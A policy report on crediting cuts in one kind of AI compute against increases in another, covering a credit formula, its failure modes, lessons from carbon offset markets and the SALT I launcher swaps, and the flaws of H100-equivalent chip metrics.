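# Offsetting AI compute: crediting reductions in one kind of compute against increases in another

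## What a compute offset is

A compute offset lets an AI developer or a country use more of one kind of compute because it or someone else has cut another kind. "Compute" means the computing power that builds or runs AI systems. For example, a company might use less compute to research its next model and gain the right to serve more customers with its current one. The idea comes from pollution control, where a factory can sometimes pay to reduce pollution elsewhere instead of reducing its own.

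In AI, offsetting has so far only been proposed. Much of the interest dates from the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to "pace the frontier", according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Pacing the frontier means slowing the training of new models so that safety measures can catch up. Any such slowdown raises the question of what a company may do with the chips it stops using for training.

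### Why governments count compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard for an inspector to detect. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer. Companies can report how much computing they do, and others can check the figure. A small number of firms control the key steps of chip manufacture. Compute is also a rough indicator of capability, because models trained with more of it tend to perform better.

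The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one basic arithmetic step. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, the number of operations it can do each second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the speed on the dial. A limit on how many chips a company owns is a limit on speed, and a limit on what goes into one model is a limit on distance. (Companies own chips of many types, so some proposals first convert them all into multiples of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.)

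Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces the model by feeding text through it in fragments called tokens and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Both have a standard rough estimate, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through a model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about two operations per parameter. Inference needs nothing more. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, and this costs about twice as much as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025), the paper on an open code-writing model, explains, the software has to compute corrections with respect to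 both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. Two plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Running that model takes about 7.6 billion FLOP per token, so inference overtakes training after roughly 9.9 trillion tokens, three times the number used in training. The factor of three holds for any model that fits the two estimates. Popular services reach that scale. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that one 750-token exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day, that is close to 10²⁷ FLOP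 a year, about the amount they give for training a state-of-the-art model. A trade between training and inference therefore involves large amounts of compute on both sides.

The estimates are for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and they leave out the extra compute needed to relate tokens to one another in very long texts.

### Three arrangements, and a threshold

People use the language of trading and offsetting for arrangements that work quite differently, and the differences decide what an inspector has to know.

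Under allowance trading, a government fixes the total. Shortell, Goodson and colleagues (2026) describe the carbon version, in which a company must hold a permit, called an allowance, for each ton it emits, and can buy permits from other companies. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes the same system for compute, in which a regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and developers would trade permits under the cap. If one developer sells ten units to another, the buyer's limit rises by ten, the seller's falls by ten, and the total stays the same. The regulator only has to compare each company's use with the permits it holds, and doesn't need to estimate what the seller would have done without the trade.

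An offset credit is a new right created by a reduction. In the credit programmes that Bornstein and Bedi describe, a company that stays below a baseline receives credits for the difference and can sell them to companies that exceed it. They point out that such a programme does not cap the total, since in a growing industry every new entrant can earn credits too. Accepting credits in a capped market changes the cap itself. Heatmap reports that the European Commission has before it an option for its carbon market in which each carbon-removal credit that a public authority buys would put an additional allowance on the market, on top of the cap. The extra allowance does no harm if the removal is real, but otherwise it simply raises the cap.

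Reallocation happens inside one company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D (the research, experiments and training that make AI systems more capable) and 19% on serving customers. After reallocation, capabilities R&D gets about 20% and customers get 51%. No one issues a right or sells anything. One share grows because another shrinks. The equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) expresses only this tradeoff, dividing a developer's compute among customers, capability research and safety research in shares that add up to one. IFP, a US policy institute, proposes something closer to a credit. Once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, government would reward companies for moving resources out of it and into inference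 and new applications.

A plain compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, gives no credit for staying below it, so a developer has nothing to save, sell or use later. The developer adds up the compute that went into a model and takes on legal duties if the total passes the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such thresholds as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. The European Commission lets developers leave some compute out of the total, such as safety evaluations that add nothing to a model's abilities. This exclusion isn't a credit, because more safety testing doesn't let a developer use more training compute before reaching the threshold.

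### The credit formula

For an offset credit, everything turns on the size of the reward, which a short formula can express:

credit = d × r × (B − Q)

B is the baseline, the compute that the company would have used without the scheme, and Q is its measured use. The exchange rate r is how many units of the other kind of compute count as equal to one unit of the kind the company cut. The discount d, between 0 and 1, withholds part of the credit because the other numbers are uncertain. B − Q is Bornstein and Bedi's difference below a baseline. This report adds r and d for the case where the company cuts one kind of compute and wants to use the credit for another.

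Suppose the baseline for training compute is 100 units and measured use is 70, a reduction of 30. One unit of training compute counts as half a unit of the other kind, and the regulator sets the discount at 0.8. The credit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 30, or 12 units of the other kind.

Now suppose the company had already cancelled a project, and its use would have fallen to 80 without the scheme. Only 10 of the 30 units are then a response to the scheme, so it should have permitted an increase of 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 units, which is 8 fewer than it did. The company failed the condition called additionality, which requires that a credited reduction would not have happened anyway.

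### Four ways to fail

That cancelled project is a case of a **false baseline**. The baseline was too high by a quarter, but the credit came out three times too large because it depends on the difference between two big numbers. Nobody can observe a baseline, because it describes something that did not happen. Setting one is harder than usual for AI because compute use grows so fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that total compute doubles every six months. On that trend, a company using 100 units today could set its baseline for six months' time at 200, use 170, and claim a reduction of 30 even though its use had risen by 70. A baseline fixed at today's 100 would have the opposite fault and give no credit to a company that really had held back.

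A **false measurement** is an error in Q. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30% of the reported figure. That margin seems reasonable for deciding whether a model falls above or below a line, but it would be far too wide for a credit scheme. If the reported figure is 70, the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 91, and the credit actually earned anywhere from 20.4 down to 3.6. Some of the error will be self-serving. In the website version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) list the mislabelling of capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and add that it can happen without explicit deception, as staff learn to describe their projects in whatever way the rule favours.

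A **wrong exchange rate** is harder to spot, because every entry in the accounts can be correct. If the proper value of r in the example were 0.25, the company would have earned 6 units, not 12. One way to set r is to count operations, since giving up one training token frees enough operations for three tokens of inference. But a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities cares how much a cut slows their development, which may not be proportional to operations. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a cut from 100 units to 70 slows progress by about 16%, and a further cut from 70 to 40 slows it by another 20 percentage points of the original pace. A single fixed rate would therefore give the wrong credit for at least one of the two cuts. The proper rate can also change over time. *The Role of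 Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, a company that saved its 12 units of training credit for a year and a half could do as much with them as it could have done with 48 at the start.

With **leakage**, the restricted work moves somewhere the scheme does not count. The figure of 70 may be right for the chips that the scheme covers while 10 more units run in a rented data centre abroad. The real reduction is then 20, and the credit should have been 8. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, regards doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors as a way around essentially any limit on the inputs to AI research. Bornstein and Bedi expect whole companies to relocate if permits cost too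 much, and call it "AI leakage". The work can also leak from one kind of compute to another. Larsen and Dean keep a separate entry for customer traffic that later feeds into training, and a credit that allowed more of this traffic would undo part of the cut.

A discount helps with honest errors, but much less against a developer who knows its own plans better than the regulator does and applies for credit only where the baseline is generous. In the example, the 10 units of real reduction were worth 5 units at the stated exchange rate, so d would have had to be one third to cover the error. At that level, a company with 30 units of real reduction would receive a third of the credit they were worth and might well not apply, which would leave the scheme to companies whose reductions were doubtful.

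### The case for offsets

Offsets can lower the cost of meeting a limit on compute. Suppose an authority wants two developers to cut their training compute by a total of 20 units, and each unit cut costs the first developer $1 million and the second $5 million. If each cuts 10 units, the total cost is $60 million. If the second pays the first to make the whole cut, training compute still falls by 20 units, but the total cost is $20 million. Both developers are better off at any price between $1 million and $5 million a unit. The World Economic Forum makes this sort of argument for tradable permits, and Bornstein and Bedi cite the record of air-pollution permits, which reduced emissions at low cost.

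Flexibility also helps when the authority cannot tell in advance which cut would lose the least value. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research, and in its model the better source depends on the circumstances. If compute freed from research can serve customers at once and finishing the frontier system is valuable, customers should give up the compute. If the value of each further unit to customers falls off quickly, the case for taking compute from research gets stronger. A rule that fixed the source in advance would sometimes require the cut that loses more value.

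The argument is strongest for allowances under a fixed cap, where a trade cannot raise the total. It is weaker for offset credits because buyers look for the cheapest reductions, and the cheapest to supply are those that would have happened anyway.

### Whether any law grants such credits

We found no law in force that credits a reduction in compute, though our search did not cover state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, or the AI statutes of Asian countries. The European Commission's instructions for counting compute under the AI Act add it up and give no credit for reductions. Nautilus reports that the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in operation, let alone in the text of a bill.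 Larsen and Dean treat a legal duty as something that may come later, after companies have built the accounting voluntarily. Even after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 congressional elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a strong AI bill to face a president who opposes binding rules and can veto it.

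## Two earlier offset schemes: carbon credits and missile launchers

No government has yet credited a cut in compute, so evidence on how offsets behave must come from other fields. Carbon markets have paid for reductions in greenhouse gases on a very large scale. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could deploy more missile launchers at sea if it scrapped the same number of old ones. Most of the problems with the carbon schemes came from the baseline. The missile agreement hardly needed a baseline, but it counted launchers even though the danger came from warheads.

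### How a project earns carbon credits

One carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or for the amount of another gas that warms the climate as much. To earn credits, a developer calculates B − Q from the credit formula for a project's emissions and subtracts any emissions that the project pushed elsewhere. An auditor checks the claim and a registry issues the credits. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) evaluates past projects by dividing independent researchers' estimates of the reduction, excluding whatever would have happened anyway, by the number of credits the project received. A result of 50% means that half the credits stood for real reductions.

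The buyer of a carbon credit uses it to keep emitting, so total emissions stay the same if the credit represents an equal reduction elsewhere and rise if it represents none.

### HFC-23: a by-product worth more than the product

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let industrialised countries use credits from projects in developing countries. For years its biggest source of credits was the destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that 19 such projects had earned 288 million credits by May 2011, about half of all those the CDM had issued. Their total later passed 540 million.

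HFC-23 warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so destroying a little of it earned a lot of credits. In a comment to the UN, the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, calculated that at $10 a credit, a plant would earn about $4.50 in credits for every kilogram of refrigerant it made. That was more than twice what the refrigerant cost to make, so the plant could have given it away and still made a profit. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destroying the gas at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008.

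An operator in that position has a reason to produce more waste. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found in the projects' own data that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The clearest comparison comes from two of the 19 projects, the only ones with such periods. But plants in Russia behaved the same way under a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Probst and colleagues report that the Russian plants' waste gas rose abruptly when producing more of it began to earn more credits. The amount of another gas, SF₆, reached 85 times the standard international estimate.

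This false baseline was especially bad because the seller controlled it. The rules assumed that a plant would have gone on making HFC-23 at its historical rate or higher, so gas that the operator made in order to destroy it counted as gas that would have existed anyway. As far as anyone has shown, a tonne of HFC-23 does as much damage as the exchange rate implied, but the high rate made the weak baseline worth exploiting. A compute scheme would have the same weakness if a company could plan training runs it did not need and then earn credit for cancelling them.

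There is a serious defence of these projects. Carbon Pulse reports an analysis of 12 of them, in China and Mexico, which found that the credits they had not earned were nearly balanced by real reductions for which they got no credit. On average, then, the projects had little effect on net emissions, as an offset should. But this average does not show that the incentive was harmless. Probst and colleagues estimated that 68% of HFC-23 credits represented real reductions, by far the highest share among the six project types they could assess.

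HFC-23 projects did so well because they were strong on additionality. Without credits or a legal duty, a plant has no business reason to destroy its waste gas, so most of the destruction happened because of the scheme. Wind farms are weak on additionality because they earn most of their money from electricity, and credits add too little to determine whether developers build them. Probst and colleagues recount that developers in India built some wind farms without credits, on sites that were less windy and further from the grid than the sites of farms that received credits.

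A fixed limit on how much gas per kilogram of refrigerant can earn credit works better than the more obvious fix, a flat discount, because gas above the limit earns nothing. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article of the same title, reports his proposal to issue credits for only a proportion of the reductions, and argues that the underlying fault was in the institutions. A flat discount would have had to be severe. In the Oeko-Institut's example, a credit sells for $10 and destroying the gas costs 30 cents per credit. Leaving aside any other cost of making the extra gas, an operator would profit from making it unless the discount removed at least 97% of the credit. The CDM's board eventually revised its method, but most plants never used the new version because there was little demand left for credits and they had stopped applying.

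### California's forests

One response to exaggerated baselines was to set them by a standard rule instead of letting each project argue for its own. California's carbon market, which covers about 75% of the state's emissions, uses such a rule. The state had issued about 193 million offset credits by September 2020, more than 80% of them to forest projects, according to *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). Most of the forest credits went to owners at the start of a project, for trees that were already standing.

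The calculation takes the carbon in the forest today and subtracts a baseline, the average carbon the forest would hold over the next 100 years if the owner managed it without payment. The owner models that future and earns more credits by assuming more logging. To prevent abuse, the rules don't let the baseline fall below "common practice", the average for similar forests in the region. Badgley and colleagues found that 89% of projects set their baseline within 5% of the lowest value allowed, so for most projects the regional average, in effect, became the baseline.

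The regional averages also lumped together very different forests. In the Southern Cascades, the official average for mixed conifers was 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but the wetter western part of the region, near the Pacific coast, averaged 150.5. An owner there with an ordinary forest could start with a surplus of 28.7 tonnes per acre without changing anything, and most of the region's projects were in that part. In New Mexico, one project made up mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrolled as a type of woodland whose official average was zero. It earned 4.4 million credits at the outset, but should have earned none when compared with similar forests.

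To measure the error across the programme, Badgley and colleagues transcribed the projects' public records and checked that they could reproduce the official credit calculations, which they could almost exactly. They then matched the tree species in each project to a forest type, using a classifier trained on US Forest Service survey plots, and recalculated the average from plots of that type alone. The records were good enough to do this for 65 projects, which had received 102.1 million credits in total. Of these, 30.0 million, or 29.4%, should not have been issued (90% confidence interval 20.1% to 37.8%), after subtracting the shortfall in the few projects that had received too few.

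This design has the advantage of not requiring a guess about what any owner would have done. It keeps the programme's own logic and corrects only the average. For the same reason, it does not test additionality, and studies that tested it directly found worse results. Probst and colleagues describe one that compared 90 projects with similar land outside the programme over five years and found no significant change in management overall. Timber investment companies logged less, but other owners logged more. The enrolled land had also been logged more lightly than average for decades before its owners joined.

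A regulator who set a baseline for training compute at the industry average would invite what economists call adverse selection, since every company already below the average could collect credits without changing anything. The older alternative, letting each company argue for its own baseline, invites exaggeration. I don't think a regulator can avoid both problems entirely, though comparing like with like clearly reduces adverse selection.

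California's programme did get its record-keeping right. The state published the project files, so outsiders could find the mistake, calculate its size and value it at about $410 million.

### How much of the carbon market was real

Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and 972 million credits, about a fifth of the credits the main schemes had issued. They estimate that less than 16% of those 972 million credits represented real reductions.

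| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Plants made extra waste gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Developers chose unrealistic reference areas |
| SF₆ destruction | 16% | Plants made far more extra waste gas |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Surveys overstated how much stoves saved |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Developers would have built the farms anyway |
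| Forest management in the US | No significant reduction | Owners enrolled land they were logging lightly |

The headline number is uncertain. Probst and colleagues entered zero where the studies found no statistically significant reduction, which could understate the real reductions because a small effect can easily fail to reach significance. Two teams that examined the same 26 deforestation projects put the share of credits backed by real reductions at 10.5% and 18.5%, and agreed only moderately about which projects were good. The estimate could also be too high, because it leaves out double counting and the risk that a protected forest later burns down. I think the broad conclusion stands, because even a generous correction would leave most of these credits with no real reduction behind them.

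The cookstoves are the clearest example of a false measurement. A developer gives households a stove that burns less wood and claims credit for the wood saved. In a randomised trial of one such project in India, 96 of 187 households received the new stove, and their firewood use did not differ significantly from the others'. Four in ten of the households with the new stove also kept using the old one. Most crediting methods relied on occasional surveys, in which people tend to give the answer they think the visitor wants. The one method that metered stoves or fuel directly had the lowest risk of excess credits.

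Several reforms each try to limit part of the damage. Some registries have stopped accepting categories of project where additionality is implausible, such as wind power in most countries. Forest schemes hold back some credits in a shared reserve, called a buffer pool, to cover losses from fire and other reversals. These reserves seem too small, and one reassessment of 57 projects found that developers had received 26.5% more credits than they would have with proper allowance for the risk. A buffer pool also doesn't correct a bad baseline. California can cancel credits after issuing them. *California air resources board forest carbon protocol invalidates offsets* describes a rule that allows this for up to eight years if credits exceed the true figure by more than 5%. It is less clear how this helps when a project followed the rules and the regulator's own average was wrong.

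A limit on offset use is cruder, but it lets the regulator know the worst case in advance without working out which credits represent no real reduction. Suppose a cap allows 100 units of emissions and companies may use credits for 5 more. If 30% of the credits represent no real reduction, emissions exceed the intended level by 1.5 units, and if none of the credits are real, they exceed it by 5.

### Scrapping launchers to build launchers

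The missile agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. Under the Interim Agreement of May 1972, which was to last five years, neither superpower could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Launchers on submarines could increase, but only by replacement. The text, in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I*, sets these numbers:

| | Submarine launchers before any replacement | Ceiling with replacement | Most that a country could add | Modern submarines allowed |
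|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 | 710 | 54 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 210 | 62 |

Each added launcher had to replace one of an older type, either a land-based launcher deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. This was in effect an offset credit, exchanged one for one with no discount. Because the credit came from removing an existing launcher, nobody had to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, which is the estimate that made so many carbon credits fail. A country might well have scrapped some obsolete launchers anyway, so additionality was doubtful here too, but at worst a non-additional swap left the total number of launchers unchanged.

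People did argue about baselines when they judged the ceilings themselves. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes, pointed out that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, so a ceiling of 62 looked like a success. A critique in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objected that this defence compared the ceilings with a presumed future and ignored the levels at the start of the talks. Compared with those levels, the ceiling was an increase.

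The agreement also required dismantling to begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, worked out detailed procedures, which took effect in July 1974. CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) quotes them. A country had to finish dismantling within four months of the start of sea trials. At a missile silo, crews had to remove the missiles and launch equipment, dismantle or destroy the doors and launch tube, and leave the hole open for six months before filling it in, so that the other side's satellites could see it. In general, satellites had to be able to detect any attempt to bring a site back into use, and reactivating it could not be much quicker than building a new one. An AI company that only switched off a data centre would fall far short of that standard.

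By about 1 March 1976 the Soviet Union should have fully dismantled 51 launchers, but it had finished only eight. The other 43 were still standing or only partly dismantled, although their replacements had been in trials for four months or more. American satellites detected this. In April the Soviets admitted the delay and promised to finish by 1 June, and on that day they declared all 51 dismantled. The CIA still found equipment at some sites that autumn, but another memo, the CIA's *US Posture Toward Soviets on SALT Compliance Issues* (1976), shows that the United States had told the Soviets that they had met the "major requirements" and that it wanted to discuss the rest in the commission.

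I think verification worked reasonably well here. The rule had a date and a number, so both sides could see that it had been broken, and there was a commission to hear the complaint. The commission met in private. Its American head, Robert Buchheim, defended this in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), saying it made the exchanges more candid. But it also meant that outside researchers could not check the accounts the way they later did in California.

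### One launcher, ten warheads

The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. By 1972 the United States had MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union had more launchers, 2,348 to 1,710 according to *SALT Treaties*, but far fewer warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a White House letter of June 1972 that listed about 5,900 warheads for the American launchers and 3,700 for the Soviet ones.

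American leaders knew about this gap and wanted to keep it. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had the advantage. That advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. These missiles were also bigger. *Edward L. Rowny*, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history of an American general, lists three warheads for the Minuteman III, the most for any American land-based missile it includes, and four, six and ten for the three new Soviet types.

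The Soviet figures for June 1979, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces, show how little the launcher count revealed about the number of warheads. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 land-based launchers and 950 on submarines, for a total of 2,348, the same as in 1972. Since then it had added the full 210 submarine launchers and removed about as many on land, so the one-for-one rule had worked as intended. (Sources differ slightly on the number of land-based launchers in 1972.) But 752 of the launchers now held missiles with multiple warheads, 608 of them on land. If each of those 608 missiles carried four to ten warheads, together they carried about 2,400 to 6,100.

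This is a wrong exchange rate. Most of the growth did not depend on the replacement rule, because the agreement separately allowed both sides to modernise the missiles in their existing launchers. The negotiators had tried to keep a launcher roughly constant by banning the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones and agreeing that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15%. But they could not agree on what a heavy missile was, and limiting the size of a silo does little to limit the number of warheads on the missile inside it. They counted launchers largely because satellites could see them but could not see the warheads inside a missile.

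There was leakage as well. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons uncontrolled would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The agreement left out bombers, and the United States dropped its demand for a ban on mobile land-based launchers, declaring only that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviets worried about submarines belonging to America's NATO allies and claimed the right to build more of their own if the allies did. The United States rejected the claim.

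The two governments partly corrected the exchange rate at Vladivostok in November 1974, in a framework for the next treaty. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRV systems. Bombers now counted, and missiles with several warheads had their own limit, but that limit still counted a missile with three warheads the same as one with ten.

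## Exchanging one kind of chip for another

A compute scheme that counted chips would repeat the mistake missile negotiators made when they counted launchers and not warheads, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Companies replace their chips every few years, so even a scheme just to hold computing power steady would need an exchange rate between chip types. The usual rate compares the chips' top arithmetic speeds, which are easy to look up. But a company that swapped chips at this rate could roughly triple its inference capacity without changing its official total.

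### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, converts every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit rate)

The 8 bits are the binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now use them widely for both training and inference. It counts "dense" operations, which exclude the gain from skipping zeros, a shortcut that can double the advertised speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

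The same calculation works for any chip with a published rating. The first three rows below use specifications that GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* takes from Nvidia's documents. The last row uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) for a 256-chip rack, divided by 256. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (teraFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
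|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 |
| L4 | 242 | 0.12 | 24 GB | 0.3 |
| Groq LP30 | about 1,230 | 0.62 | 0.5 GB | about 156 |

Even "peak rate" can mean several things. In their cap-and-trade proposal, Bornstein and Bedi rate the H100 at 133.8 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. That is the speed of the chip's general-purpose circuits, but AI software does most of its arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply large grids of numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. The tensor cores' 16-bit rate should therefore be about half their 8-bit rate of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 990 teraFLOP/s, which is 7.4 times Bornstein and Bedi's figure.

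Well-optimised software typically gets 35 to 50% of the peak, or about 350 to 500 teraFLOP/s, so the time chips spend waiting for data doesn't justify a figure as low as 133.8. The error would cancel out if the authority rated every chip the same way. But if it rated the H100 by its general circuits and the H200 by its tensor cores, one H200 would count as more than seven H100s, although the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

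### Why peak speed misleads

Epoch AI itself calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. The H200, for example, has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but more and faster memory. GMI Cloud cites Nvidia's claim that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. A company that replaced every H100 with an H200 could then serve up to 90% more users of such a model without changing its total in H100-equivalents.

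This is because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and it performs only about two operations with each one. At 8 bits, a parameter takes up one byte. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has time for about 590 operations per byte. A single request needs only about two operations per byte, so it would use about 0.3% of the chip's peak rate.

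Operators get around this by serving many requests together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. By the same calculation, about 295 simultaneous requests would keep an H100 fully busy. But each request also needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token. Long conversations can fill the memory well before the chip reaches 295 requests, leaving most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

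When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens at once, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight hardware platforms and found that the best one depended on how many requests it served together, how long the texts were and how large the model was, so no single conversion table could be right for every combination of the three.

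Groq's chip is an extreme case. A full rack of 256 counts as 159 H100-equivalents, yet it holds 128 GB of memory, less than a single H200. That memory is on the chips and is very fast, which suits small models. Tom's Hardware estimates that a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 of these chips, while a very large model needs more than a thousand. Rating chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem. As *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out, the usual statistic covers only separate high-bandwidth memory modules, so Groq's chips, which have none, would score zero.

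A large model also has to be split across chips, which then spend time exchanging data. Golden and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B needs from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the type. Groq's chips ranked among the best for generating text with this model until the calculation included communication time. Even between Nvidia's recent B200s, the links are slow compared with the memory. Eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, while the network between them has 14.4, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

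In a thought experiment, ChinaTalk compares two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, closely linked in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million, most of them old or weak. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train and serve the next generation of models. The example provides no measurements, but it shows a real limitation of H100-equivalents, which can be added up across a country even when the chips cannot work together on one job.

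Number formats cause a further error. Epoch AI justifies comparing chips at 8 bits by saying that speed usually rises in proportion as numbers get shorter, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same at any length. This is true only of lengths that both chips can handle. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers at roughly twice their 8-bit speed. The older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, gain no speed from 4-bit numbers, and a comparison at 8 bits misses this difference.

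### Epoch AI's inference index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and communication with other chips as well as their arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task, such as repairing a program, in many steps.

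*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report, describes the reference workload. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. This is demanding on memory and fairly light on arithmetic, so chips with a lot of fast memory and good links do best. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200.

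Li combines the index with Epoch AI's sales estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and estimates that the inference capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6 times, while their peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6 times. The Russian report gives the period as the year to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90% range for inference growth as 4.2 to 5.1. By the end of that period, Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak arithmetic. The other chips supplied 27% of the inference capacity with the other half of the arithmetic, so an H100-equivalent of Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as an H100-equivalent of other chips (73 ÷ 27).

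These estimates describe what the hardware could do and do not account for how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open model, the GB300 reached about half the modelled throughput. This shortfall matters less for a chip swap, because the ratio between the two chips would still be eight if the H200 also fell short by half. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Hopper chips struggled to serve Kimi K3, partly because developers had not tuned the software for them, so the true ratio for that model could be above eight.

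Using a single workload is a more serious limitation. In Quilici and colleagues' tests with another large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and one in ten had more than 272,000. Requests in AA-AgentPerf, a rival benchmark, average about 27,000 tokens, according to NVIDIA. The index's 262,000 tokens are therefore typical of long sessions, and a chip with a lot of memory has less of an advantage in short ones.

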